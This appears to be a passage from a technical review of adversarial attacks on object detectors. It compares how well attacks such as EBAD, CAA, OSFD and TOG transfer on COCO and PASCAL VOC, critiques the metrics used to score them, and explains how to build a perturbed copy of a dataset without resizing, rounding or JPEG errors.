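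Preprocessing can also undo a perturbation, as resizing largely did with DAG. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so opposite changes can cancel out. For example, halving the resolution by averaging pairs turns a row of pixel changes (8, −8, 8, 8) into (0, 8). Winter and colleagues tested the effect of resizing with AFOG on DETR, at an L∞ norm of 30. DETR's mAP was 13.2 on attacked images at the size the attack uses internally. After they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, it was 66.6, compared with 80.3 on clean images.

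### Transformers and text prompts

DINO is the main exception to the recent success of transfer attacks. OSFD perturbations generated using Faster R-CNN reduced its mAP by 15 per cent, those using YOLOv3 by 27 per cent, and those using a Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone by 40 per cent. DINO also has a Swin backbone, though a larger one, so the larger drop suggests that a similar backbone helps the attacker here too.

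Winter and colleagues' results don't support a simple division between convolutional networks and transformers, though they describe the problem as a gap between the two. DETR has a transformer and was highly vulnerable, probably because its features come from a convolutional backbone. The Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone lost 86 per cent to perturbations from YOLOv3, so a transformer backbone isn't enough to resist OSFD either. DINO was also the most accurate detector in the test, had the largest Swin backbone and never served as a surrogate, any of which could explain part of its resistance.

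Open-vocabulary detectors find objects named in a text prompt, and the attacker may not know the prompt in advance either. Class scores depend on the prompt's wording, so a perturbation that hides a dog when the prompt is "dog" might not hide it when the prompt is "animal" or "pet". An attack on image features, such as OSFD, might depend less on the wording because it doesn't target a class score. Nguyen and colleagues include detectors with vision-language pretraining in their evaluation and list defence against attacks that combine images and text as an open problem.

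## Measuring the damage to detections and the visibility of the change

Most attack papers report how far mAP fell and what ε the attack used. These two numbers aren't enough to compare attacks, because the same fall in mAP can come from missed objects, wrong labels or false boxes, and changes with the same ε can be faint in one attack and obvious in another.

### What a fall in mAP hides

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a person and a bicycle, and a detector finds all three. After an attack, it returns these four boxes instead.

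| Label and confidence | Position | IoU with the nearest object |
|---|---|---|
| "cat", 0.90 | on the dog | 0.80 |
| "chair", 0.80 | on an empty wall | 0 |
| "person", 0.70 | on the person | 0.75 |
| "bicycle", 0.60 | partly on the bicycle | 0.40 |

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, only the person is detected correctly. AP is 1 for people and 0 for dogs and bicycles, so mAP over the three annotated classes is 0.33. The mAP would also be 0.33 if the detector had missed the dog and the bicycle, or if it had placed all three boxes perfectly but labeled the dog a cat and the bicycle a motorbike.

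False detections that score below the weakest correct detection do not change AP, however many there are, because each correct detection contributes the precision at its own rank, which depends only on the boxes that score higher. This may be one reason why Phantom Sponges, an attack designed to produce thousands of false boxes, lowered YOLOv3's mAP by only 16 per cent in tests by Winter and colleagues.

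### Scoring location and class separately

To separate these errors, Winter and colleagues report two scores alongside mAP. The first, AP_loc, is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a box is correct if it covers an object, whatever its label. In the example, the "cat" and "person" boxes are now correct, with precisions of 1.00 and 0.67. Each adds a third to recall, so AP_loc is (1.00 + 0.67) / 3, or 0.56.

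The other score is the classification success ratio (CSR):

CSR = (TP₁ + TP₂ + … + TP_C) / N

Here TP_c is the number of objects of class c that the detector finds and labels correctly, C is the number of classes, and N is the number of annotated objects. For each object, the evaluator takes the highest-confidence box whose IoU with the object exceeds the threshold and checks its label. The person passes, but the dog fails because its box is labelled "cat", and the bicycle fails because no box has a high enough IoU, so CSR is 1/3.

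Other attacks on the same photograph would give these scores.

| Result of the attack | mAP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four boxes above | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Dog and bicycle missed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Dog and bicycle mislabelled, boxes unchanged | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| All three correct, plus two false chairs with higher confidence | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

In the last case, mAP stays at 1.00 only because this photograph has no annotated chairs. Over a whole dataset, the false chair detections would lower the AP for chairs.

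Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but a missed object stays in the denominator and lowers the score as much as a mislabelled one, so CSR has to be read together with AP_loc. They also call CSR equivalent to recall over all classes, although their matching rule is stricter. If a dog has a "cat" box at 0.90 and a "dog" box at 0.85, it counts as found under recall but as misclassified under CSR.

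Comparing the two scores can show what an attack did. On YOLOv3, OSFD reduced AP_loc from 79.6 to 5.2 but CSR only from 85.8 to 25.6, so the detector still found and correctly labelled about a quarter of the objects. With AP_loc at 5.2, precision over that quarter must have averaged 0.20 or less, so roughly four in five of the boxes at those ranks were false. EBAD lowered the same detector's CSR by 51 per cent and its AP_loc by 20 per cent, which fits an attack that changes labels and mostly leaves boxes alone.

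### False positives, missed objects and attack success

The missed-object rate, or false negative rate, is the share of annotated objects that the detector fails to find, which equals 1 minus recall. In the example, it is 2/3 if a detection must have the correct label to count and 1/3 otherwise.

"False positive rate" has two meanings. Winter and colleagues define it as the share of reported boxes that are wrong, which is 3/4 in the example. Nguyen and colleagues use the textbook formula FP / (FP + TN), where TN is the number of true negatives. A detector has no natural count of true negatives, because any part of the background where it reports nothing could be one. If every unreported candidate box in YOLOv3 counted as a true negative, three false detections among 10,647 candidates would give a rate of about 0.0003. The share of wrong boxes is more useful, and Daedalus's false positive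 rates of 90 per cent and above are calculated this way.

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal, and each paper sets its own goal.

- For EBAD, Cai and colleagues require the chosen false label to appear on the attacked object, with an IoU above 0.3. The label must be one that the detector did not report on the clean image.
- *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* adds a condition: a separate check must find nothing inconsistent in the full list of detected objects.
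- DPAttack, which changes scattered pixels on the objects, succeeds only if the detector reports no boxes in the image.
- ASC, which changes pixels along an object's outline, treats a prediction as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence exceeds a threshold that varies between detectors.
- ShiftAttack counts objects instead of images. An object counts if it has no correct box but still has a false positive with the right label and an acceptable IoU.

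The four boxes in the example would count as a success under EBAD's definition if "cat" was the chosen label, and as a failure under DPAttack's. The bicycle might count under ShiftAttack's definition, depending on whether an IoU of 0.40 is acceptable. Because these definitions differ, Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their comparison.

### Measuring how visible a perturbation is

The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any single pixel value. On a colour image of 500 by 375 pixels, changing one value by 100 gives an L∞ norm of 100, while changing all 562,500 values by 5 gives an L∞ norm of 5. The single altered pixel would be much harder to notice. The L2 norm reverses the ranking, giving 100 for the single change and 3,750 for the change to all values.

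For a given pattern of changes, L2 grows with the size of the image. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) removes this effect by using the mean squared error (MSE):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the highest possible pixel value, usually 255. A higher PSNR means less distortion. The single altered pixel value has a PSNR of 65.6 decibels, and the uniform change of 5 has 34.2. For images of the same size, PSNR always ranks perturbations in the same order as L2, so it matches human vision no better than L2 does. Brightening every pixel by 5 gives the same PSNR as randomly adding or subtracting 5, although only the random change adds grain.

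The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small regions of the two images. It multiplies three terms, for average brightness, contrast and the correlation between the pixel values. If the average brightness is the same, the usual form reduces to

SSIM = (2σ_xx′ + k) / (σ_x² + σ_x′² + k)

where σ_x and σ_x′ are the standard deviations of the original and attacked regions, σ_xx′ is their covariance, and k is a constant, commonly 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Take random noise with a standard deviation of 5. On a patch of smooth sky with a standard deviation of 2, SSIM falls to 0.73. On grass with a standard deviation of 40, the same noise leaves it at 0.99. This matches the experience that noise is easy to see on a smooth surface and hard to see in texture.

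Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network trained to classify photographs and measures the L2 distance between their internal features. Lower values mean more similar images. LPIPS is used because experiments have found that such distances agree with human judgements better than the older measures do.

Winter and colleagues measured all of these except PSNR on attacked PASCAL VOC images. The rows are in order of LPIPS.

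| Attack | L∞ | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD on Faster R-CNN, ε = 5 | 7.0 | 7,708 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OSFD on YOLOv3, ε = 5 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
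| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

The researchers looked at the images and judged changes hardly perceptible at an LPIPS below 0.2, but saw artefacts above 0.3. They present this as an observation, not a tested threshold.

Winter and colleagues' main example against the L∞ norm is OSFD computed on YOLOv3. It has the lowest L∞ norm, 7, but its LPIPS is nearly double that of EBAD at ε = 10 (0.19 in the paper's text, against 0.11). The two OSFD values come from different versions of the image, which weakens the example. OSFD resizes images internally, and they measured L∞ at that size, then resized the images back before measuring L2, SSIM and LPIPS.

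The L2 values confirm that resizing added to OSFD's visible distortion. PASCAL VOC images are at most 500 pixels on each side, so a perturbation that changes no value by more than 7 can't have an L2 norm above about 6,060. The measured average is 8,256.

Other rows are evidence against L∞ without this problem. At ε = 10, CAA's L∞ norm is more than four times EBAD's, but their LPIPS values are close, at 0.13 and 0.11. Phantom Sponges has three times the L∞ norm of EBAD at ε = 30 but a much lower LPIPS. The L2 norm does better, with only one pair of neighbouring rows in the wrong order. SSIM ranks all eight rows in the same order as LPIPS, so these results give little reason to prefer either one.

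An average can also hide images where the change is obvious. For CAA at ε = 30, LPIPS has a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Winter and colleagues conclude that visibility should be judged image by image.

Perturbations that transfer better to other detectors are usually more visible. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* measured visibility with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images. FID rose almost in proportion to how well the perturbations transferred. Comparing attacks on transfer is therefore fair only if they are about equally visible.

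### What ε means in EBAD, CAA and OSFD

In EBAD, ε limits the finished perturbation, and the measured L∞ norms are exactly 10, 30 and 50.

The update rule in Cai and colleagues' CAA paper uses ε as the size of each step, so three steps of 10 in the same direction change a pixel value by 30, whereas EBAD would limit the change to 10. But the paper's results list 10, 20 and 30 as limits on the L∞ norm. Winter and colleagues' measurements fit the update rule better, since the largest change averaged 43.5 at ε = 10. Only a small share of pixels can have changed that much, because CAA's L2 norm is only 14 per cent higher than EBAD's.

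With ε = 5, OSFD's perturbation had an L∞ norm of 7.0 on every image, even at the attack's internal image size. For Phantom Sponges, ε limits the L2 norm instead.

These differences matter because an attack's success depends heavily on the limit set on the size of the perturbation. EBAD's success rate against DETR doubled when that limit rose from 10 to 30. If CAA ran in the EBAD paper's comparison as it did for Winter and colleagues, it made larger changes than EBAD and still did worse, so the comparison slightly understates EBAD's lead.

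### Five attacks on COCO

Nguyen and colleagues ran five attacks on the 5,000 COCO validation images. Each attack had at most ten "queries", their term for each time an attack uses the detector's output to update its perturbation. DPatch and DPAttack had no limit on pixel changes, while the other three had an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Several published percentage drops don't match the published mAP values, so the drops below are recalculated from mAP. The time and PSNR values are for Faster R-CNN.

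| Attack | Faster R-CNN mAP | Drop (%) | YOLOv3 mAP | Drop (%) | Seconds per image | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | – | 52.8 | – | – | – |
| TOG, untargeted | 25.8 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 58.9 | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| TOG, vanishing | 40.2 | 30.8 | 32.1 | 39.2 | 6.9 | 32.2 |
| TOG, fabrication | 45.0 | 22.5 | 38.3 | 27.5 | 8.7 | 32.0 |
| EBAD, two surrogates | 45.0 | 22.5 | 42.4 | 19.7 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
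| EBAD, one surrogate | 45.1 | 22.4 | 41.2 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 31.8 |
| DPAttack (patch) | 46.5 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 14.8 | 2.4 | 25.6 |
| CAA, two surrogates | 48.4 | 16.7 | 44.3 | 16.1 | 28.6 | 33.3 |
| DPatch (patch) | 54.4 | 6.4 | 50.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 36.1 |

The paper gives 14.77 per cent for TOG-fabrication on Faster R-CNN, but the mAP values imply 22.5. On YOLOv3, it gives 60.22 per cent for untargeted TOG and 22.68 for DPAttack, but the mAP values imply 58.9 and 14.8. With the recalculated percentages, TOG-fabrication does more damage to Faster R-CNN than CAA, and DPAttack does less damage to YOLOv3 than EBAD, which reverses the published order in both cases. The mAP values, rather than the percentages, could be wrong. DPAttack's entries are especially doubtful because its times and PSNR values are identical for the two detectors.

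Untargeted TOG is clearly the strongest attack in this test, but the test probably understates even the damage TOG can do. In the original tests by Chow and colleagues, it reduced YOLOv3 to 3.52 mAP on COCO with a smaller budget and the same number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the attack for a different software library and warn that their results may differ from the original ones.

The limit of ten queries also affects the attacks unequally. DPatch normally needs at least 1,000 queries, whereas EBAD did slightly more damage with one than with ten (24.3 per cent against 22.4 on Faster R-CNN with one surrogate). This may be because EBAD uses extra queries to get one chosen label accepted, which need not lower mAP. Nguyen and colleagues suggest instead that further optimisation makes EBAD's changes fainter, but this is less likely because PSNR fell from 32.05 to 31.83, which means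 slightly more distortion.

The researchers next ran EBAD on every pairing of seven detectors as surrogate and victim, using 500 images. They concluded that robustness to white-box attacks is unrelated to robustness to black-box attacks. YOLOv3 with a small MobileNet backbone lost 43.4 per cent of its mAP to its own perturbations but only 4.4 per cent on average to those from other detectors. Across all seven detectors, the correlation between the two losses is about −0.2, but seven points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

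EBAD perturbations computed on DETR itself reduced its accuracy by only 8.0 per cent, the smallest white-box drop of the seven detectors. Perturbations computed on the other six reduced it by 7.2 to 8.8 per cent, so access to DETR's gradients gave EBAD no advantage. The small drop reflects EBAD's weakness more than DETR's robustness, since AFOG removed most of DETR's accuracy.

### Transfer compared with random noise

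In a larger transfer test, Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to create three sets of attacked COCO images, adjusting each to RetinaNet, and ran other detectors on them. They also made a set with random noise at an L∞ norm of 10. They mention 26 unseen detectors, but the results cover 23, and the attack with two surrogates had already used three of those. The table gives the percentage drop in mAP under two of the attacks for eight detectors that neither attack had used. The two-surrogate attack used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the other added FCOS and SSD.

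| Detector | Random noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates | Four, small objects | Four, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 20.9 |
| Libra R-CNN | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 33.5 | 26.6 |
| FCOS (ResNet-101) | 4.8 | 14.7 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 24.8 |
| DETR | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 15.1 | 8.3 |
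| RTMDet-X | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 19.2 | 7.2 |
| GLIP (Swin-L) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 3.5 |

Grounding DINO, a detector pretrained on images with text, lost 4.1 per cent under the attack with two surrogates, but it also lost 2.5 per cent in the control, which added only noise. Newer detectors were less sensitive to noise than most of the older ones, so part of their resistance to EBAD may be a general tolerance of small pixel changes.

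Detection performance fell most for small objects, which cover less than 32 × 32 pixels, on nearly every detector. The YOLOv3 used as a surrogate was an exception, with a drop of 23.6 per cent for small objects and 28.4 per cent for large ones. Small objects may simply be more sensitive to any disturbance, but this can't be checked against the published noise results because they are not split by object size.

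Nguyen and colleagues also used GLIP, another detector pretrained with text, as a surrogate alongside YOLOv3. They note that this pair did less damage to newer detectors than the four-surrogate group, but that comparison changes both the number and the type of surrogates. Compared with the other two-surrogate attack, the pair with GLIP did more damage to Grounding DINO with a Swin-T backbone (8.0 per cent against 5.8) and slightly less to the four RTMDet models. A surrogate similar to the target therefore seems to help somewhat.

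### Four attacks on PASCAL VOC

Winter and colleagues took detectors trained on COCO and tested them on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. Both CAA and EBAD used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, with ε = 30. The EBAD results below come from perturbations tuned to YOLOv3. The table gives the drop in mAP in per cent. For OSFD, the name in brackets is the surrogate, and the Mask R-CNN has a Swin backbone.

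| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Faster R-CNN) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
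| YOLOX | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD did far more damage than CAA or EBAD to detectors that none of the attacks had used. Its changes were also less visible, with an LPIPS of 0.20 or lower, compared with 0.31 for CAA and 0.40 for EBAD at these settings.

CAA caused a different mix of errors on an unseen detector than on its surrogates. On the surrogates, it lowered CSR more than AP_loc, as a mislabelling attack should (by 80.7 per cent against 59.7 per cent on Faster R-CNN). On DETR, the unseen detector, it lowered AP_loc more than CSR (by 35.2 per cent against 28.7 per cent), so the perturbation acted more as a general disturbance than as a way to change labels.

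Winter and colleagues attribute the weak effect of Phantom Sponges to its being designed to preserve the original detections. But they ran it with λ₁ = 1, the setting at which Shapira and colleagues did not try to preserve those detections and lost most of them. A mismatch between versions of the detector may be a better explanation, since the same problem affected TOG.

All five TOG attacks in the study lost most of their effect when Winter and colleagues ran the perturbed images on a YOLOv3 implementation other than TOG's own.

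| | TOG's YOLOv3, mAP | Other YOLOv3, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, likeliest wrong class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

Untargeted TOG removed 98 per cent of mAP from one YOLOv3 implementation and 22 per cent from the other. Nguyen and colleagues measured a loss between these, 59 per cent, though they computed the attack directly on the detector they tested. A result for "TOG on YOLOv3" therefore means little without the name of the implementation.

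The reported running time of an attack also depends on the setup. Winter and colleagues measured 17 seconds per image for EBAD, 44 for OSFD and 84 for CAA on one graphics processor. At that speed, OSFD takes about 60 hours to process the 4,952 test images. Nguyen and colleagues used a different processor and a different number of steps, and found CAA slightly faster than EBAD with two surrogates.

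### Why the two comparisons disagree

EBAD with ε = 10 lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 71 per cent in tests by Winter and colleagues and by 20 per cent in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Both teams used the same two surrogates and COCO-trained detectors from the same software library.

Much of the gap probably comes from the number of objects in the test images. EBAD tries to relabel one object per image. COCO images have about seven annotated objects on average, while PASCAL VOC test images have about two and a half. One successful relabelling therefore affects about 14 per cent of the objects in a typical COCO image and 40 per cent in a PASCAL VOC image.

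The mismatch between training and test data may add to the drop on PASCAL VOC. When Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on clean PASCAL VOC images, its mAP under the same attack rose from 22.0 to 48.7.

### Do attacks fail on transformers?

Winter and colleagues conclude that none of the attacks they tested transfers to modern transformer detectors such as DINO. In their discussion they give 27.3 per cent as OSFD's largest effect on DINO, but their results include a drop of 40.2 per cent, from 89.6 to about 53.6 mAP, with perturbations computed on the Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone. Under that attack, DINO still found and correctly labelled about 79 per cent of the objects, but AP_loc fell from 89.9 to about 51, so false or badly ranked boxes caused much of the damage.

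It is fair to say that CAA and EBAD "fail" against DINO, which lost at most 4.5 per cent under either attack, not far above the 2 to 3 per cent that Grounding DINO lost to random noise. Saying the same of OSFD overstates DINO's resistance.

Losses to CAA and EBAD don't consistently depend on architecture either. The convolutional YOLOX lost only 10.6 per cent of its mAP to CAA and 12.1 per cent to EBAD, while DETR, which has a transformer, lost more than half to each. In the COCO tests, the convolutional RTMDet-X was also much more resistant than DETR. In both comparisons, newer and more accurate detectors generally lost less, regardless of architecture.

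Attacks in other studies have also worked against transformer detectors. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced OSFD, reports strong black-box transfer to both transformer-based and convolutional detectors. Pham and colleagues computed perturbations on the largest YOLOv8 and report a success rate of 73.6 per cent against a Swin detector, compared with 80.4 per cent against Faster R-CNN. The Swin result is hard to interpret because they describe all their target detectors as having ResNet-50 backbones, and Swin is itself a backbone.

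With full access to the detector, the attacker doesn't need transfer at all, as the AFOG results of Yahn and colleagues show.

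## Making a perturbed copy of a photographic dataset

A perturbed copy of a dataset contains the original photographs, with a perturbation added to each, and the original annotated boxes. Researchers can test any detector on it with ordinary evaluation code, without running an attack themselves. Making the copy takes several small processing steps, some of which can remove much of the perturbation, while others can lower mAP for reasons unrelated to the attack.

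### Choosing the images and the surrogate

The tested detectors should not have trained on the images, and the images need public annotations. For COCO, researchers usually use the 5,000 images in the 2017 validation set. Yahn and colleagues say they used COCO's "test-dev" split and give its size as 5,000 images. That split has about 20,000 images and no public annotations, so they probably used the validation set.

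The choice of surrogate greatly affects the result. Chen and colleagues computed RAD perturbations on three detectors and tested each set of images on all the other detectors. These are some of their mAP values, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Surrogate | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | Mask R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | EfficientDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 33.4 | 38.1 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 53.9 |
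| YOLOv3 | 0.7 | 16.3 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 35.0 |
| RetinaNet | 6.1 | 2.3 | 29.3 | 25.7 | 44.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 24.2 | 25.7 | 1.1 | 26.5 | 45.4 |

Every surrogate loses nearly all of its own mAP. YOLOv3 is the best of the three for making a general test set because its perturbations do the most damage to other detectors.

The choice of surrogate can also favour one family of detectors. *Corrupting Attention* cites earlier work in which perturbations transferred readily between variants of DETR but far less to convolutional detectors such as Faster R-CNN. On a test set made with DETR as the only surrogate, Faster R-CNN would probably look more robust than it is.

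### Checking boxes and classes

COCO's annotation files describe a box by its left edge, top edge, width and height, while PASCAL VOC's files give the left, top, right and bottom edges. Code that confuses the two formats may still run. The COCO box (10, 20, 100, 80) extends from 10 to 110 horizontally and from 20 to 100 vertically. Read in the VOC format, it extends only to 100 horizontally and 80 vertically. The IoU of the two boxes is 0.68, so a perfect detection would count as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but fail at 0.75.

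Class names and numbers also have to match between the dataset and the detector. Winter and colleagues could test COCO-trained detectors on PASCAL VOC because all 20 VOC classes have a counterpart among COCO's 80, but VOC's "motorbike" and "sofa" are "motorcycle" and "couch" in COCO. COCO's class numbers also run from 1 to 90 with gaps, while most detectors number their outputs from 0 to 79. If the numbers are off by one, almost every label is wrong and mAP falls close to zero even without an attack.

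Running the detector on the clean images catches most of these mistakes. If its mAP is well below the published value, something is wrong with the boxes, the classes or the weights.

### Preprocessing and attacking the images

Detectors resize images before processing them, and many also pad them to a fixed shape. For RAD, Chen and colleagues shrank the longer side to 416 pixels for YOLOv3 and padded the image with zeros to make a square. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels becomes 416 by 312, and the remaining 104 rows, a quarter of the square, are padding. The attacker should keep δ at zero in those rows, because otherwise part of the attack may depend on pixels that are later removed with the padding.

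Preprocessing can also change the scale of the pixel values, and ε has to be rescaled to match. In Chen and colleagues' setup, YOLOv3 receives values between 0 and 1, while RetinaNet receives the original values minus an average colour. An ε of 16 is therefore 0.063 for YOLOv3 but still 16 for RetinaNet. Using 0.063 for RetinaNet would limit every change to a small fraction of one grey level, and using 16 for YOLOv3 would set no effective limit.

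After each step, AFOG projects the perturbation back to the budget. The budget must limit the change to each value separately, as an L∞ limit does, although Yahn and colleagues describe the projection as one onto a hypersphere of radius ε, which would be an L2 limit. With their ε of 0.031, an L2 limit would allow a total L2 change of only 7.9 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.01 per value if spread evenly over the 562,500 values of a 500 by 375 photograph.

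The size of ε also determines how hard the test set is. When Chen and colleagues varied ε for RAD, the mAP of unseen detectors fell especially fast between ε = 8 and ε = 12.

Running the attack takes most of the time. The times in the table are the times per image that Winter and colleagues measured on one graphics processor, multiplied by the number of images in COCO's validation and training sets.

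| Attack | Seconds per image | 5,000 validation images | 118,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 17 | 24 hours | 23 days |
| OSFD | 44 | 61 hours | 60 days |
| CAA | 84 | 117 hours | 115 days |

These are rough estimates, because the measurements used PASCAL VOC images and left out the time to save files. These attacks process each image independently, so four processors would take about a quarter of the time.

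### Tools

Winter and colleagues took their detectors from MMDetection, an open-source library with pretrained weights for many architectures, and so did Nguyen and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues used the version of the patch attack DPatch in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library. The code for RAD and Yahn and colleagues' code for AFOG are both public.

Older attack code can be hard to run. According to Winter and colleagues, the public code for EBAD, CAA and OSFD relies on earlier versions of MMDetection that don't include modern detectors such as DINO. Nguyen and colleagues left several attacks out of their comparison because the code was outdated or lacked adequate setup instructions.

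### Returning to the original size

The attacked image now has the detector's input size and may still have padding. Removing the padding from the wrong side shifts the whole picture. Suppose the 104 rows of padding are split equally between the top and bottom, but the code removes all 104 from the bottom. The picture then sits 52 rows too low, or 80 pixels at the original scale. For an object 200 pixels tall, the IoU between its old and new positions is 120 / 280, or 0.43, so even a perfect detection would fail at a threshold of 0.5.

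Resizing can change the result even more. In the AFOG test by Winter and colleagues, with an L∞ norm of 30, DETR's mAP rose from 13.23 at the size used by the attack to 66.56 after the images were returned to their original dimensions. This reduced the drop in mAP from 84 per cent to 17 per cent, even though the attack had full access to DETR's weights. Resizing may also have caused some of the remaining 17 per cent drop, but the published results include no clean images resized the same way for comparison.

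Shrinking the image weakens the perturbation. DETR commonly enlarges a 500 by 375 photograph to about 1,067 by 800, and shrinking it back merges about 4.6 pixels into one. If the changes to those pixels were independent, averaging them would roughly halve the typical change. A change of 30 would still be about 15, almost twice AFOG's usual budget of about 8, so the loss of strength can't easily explain the result. More likely, the attack depends on fine detail that the smaller image can't hold and that enlarging it again doesn't restore.

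A researcher can avoid this problem by saving the images at the size used for the attack and rescaling the annotated boxes, although other detectors may still resize the images. A researcher can also resize only δ and add it to the original photograph, which keeps the photograph sharp but still blurs the perturbation.

Making resizing part of the attack is usually better. The attacker gives δ the dimensions of the original photograph, resizes x + δ inside the loss calculation, and backpropagates through the resizing step. This optimises δ to remain effective after the surrogate's own preprocessing. The optimised image already has the original dimensions, so it can be saved without resizing.

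If the image or perturbation needs resizing afterwards, the researcher should apply the budget again, because some resizing methods overshoot at sharp edges and produce changes larger than ε.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

Attacks compute fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. The table shows what happens to a pixel value of 120 when the program rounds to the nearest whole number and when it drops the fraction.

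| Intended change | Exact value | Change after rounding | Change after cutting off the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 120.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 119.6 | 0 | −1 |
| +2 | 122 | +2 | +2 |
| +7.9 | 127.9 | +8 | +7 |

Saving an image rounds each value to a whole grey level, which removes a change of 0.4 but leaves a change of 2 intact. The rounding error is never more than half a grey level, so it matters little for an attack that changes most values by 8. It matters much more for DAG, which changes the most affected value by 0.5 in each round and the others by less. Rounding may remove many of these changes.

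Cutting off the fraction is worse because it makes the image slightly darker overall. Many programs do this by default when they convert to whole numbers. Even the change of 2 can come out wrong, because if the program stores 122 as a fraction of 255, multiplying by 255 again may give 121.99999, which becomes 121.

The last row slightly exceeds the budget because an ε of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 7.905 grey levels, which rounds up to 8. Choosing a whole number of grey levels for ε avoids this.

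### Saving without JPEG compression

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result, so weak patterns disappear. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns, which people notice less.

A checkerboard of +4 and −4 added to all three colour channels of a flat, mid-grey block disappears at a JPEG quality setting of 50. Most of the change goes into the finest pattern, with a strength of about 26. The usual step size for that pattern is 99, so 26 / 99 rounds to 0. The weaker patterns in the mixture also round to 0.

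Brightening the same block by 4, however, survives exactly, because the change has a strength of 32, a multiple of the step size of 16 for uniform brightness. At a quality of 95, the step size for the finest pattern is about 10, and most of the checkerboard survives too. The damage therefore depends on the quality setting and the shape of the perturbation. JPEG files also often store colour at a lower resolution, which can cancel opposite colour changes in neighbouring pixels.

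Winter and colleagues note that JPEG compression can incidentally weaken perturbations but isn't a complete defence. If a researcher saves a perturbed test set as JPEG, detectors tested on it may seem robust to an attack that compression has partly removed.

PNG avoids this problem because its compression is lossless. However, COCO and PASCAL VOC photographs have names ending in ".jpg", and many image libraries choose the format from the file name. A program that reuses the original names may therefore save every perturbed image as a JPEG without warning.

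### Reloading, annotating and recording

The researcher should next load the saved files and recompute the perturbation's L∞ norm and a perceptual measure such as LPIPS. If a program has swapped the red and blue channels, for example, the L∞ norm will be far above ε.

The surrogate should also have about the same mAP on the saved files as it had during the attack. In the AFOG test, this check would have given an mAP of 66.6 instead of 13.2 and revealed the problem immediately.

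The perturbed images keep the original human-drawn annotations. AFOG guides its attack with the detector's own predictions on the clean images, but those predictions would make poor ground truth, because the detector would then get a perfect score on clean images despite its mistakes.

If the saved images have a new size, the boxes need the same scaling. Shrinking a 640-pixel image to 416 pixels multiplies lengths by 0.65, so an object of 40 by 40 pixels becomes 26 by 26. The object then moves from COCO's medium group to its small group, because the limit between them is 32 by 32 pixels. To keep the groups comparable, the researcher can group objects by their original sizes.

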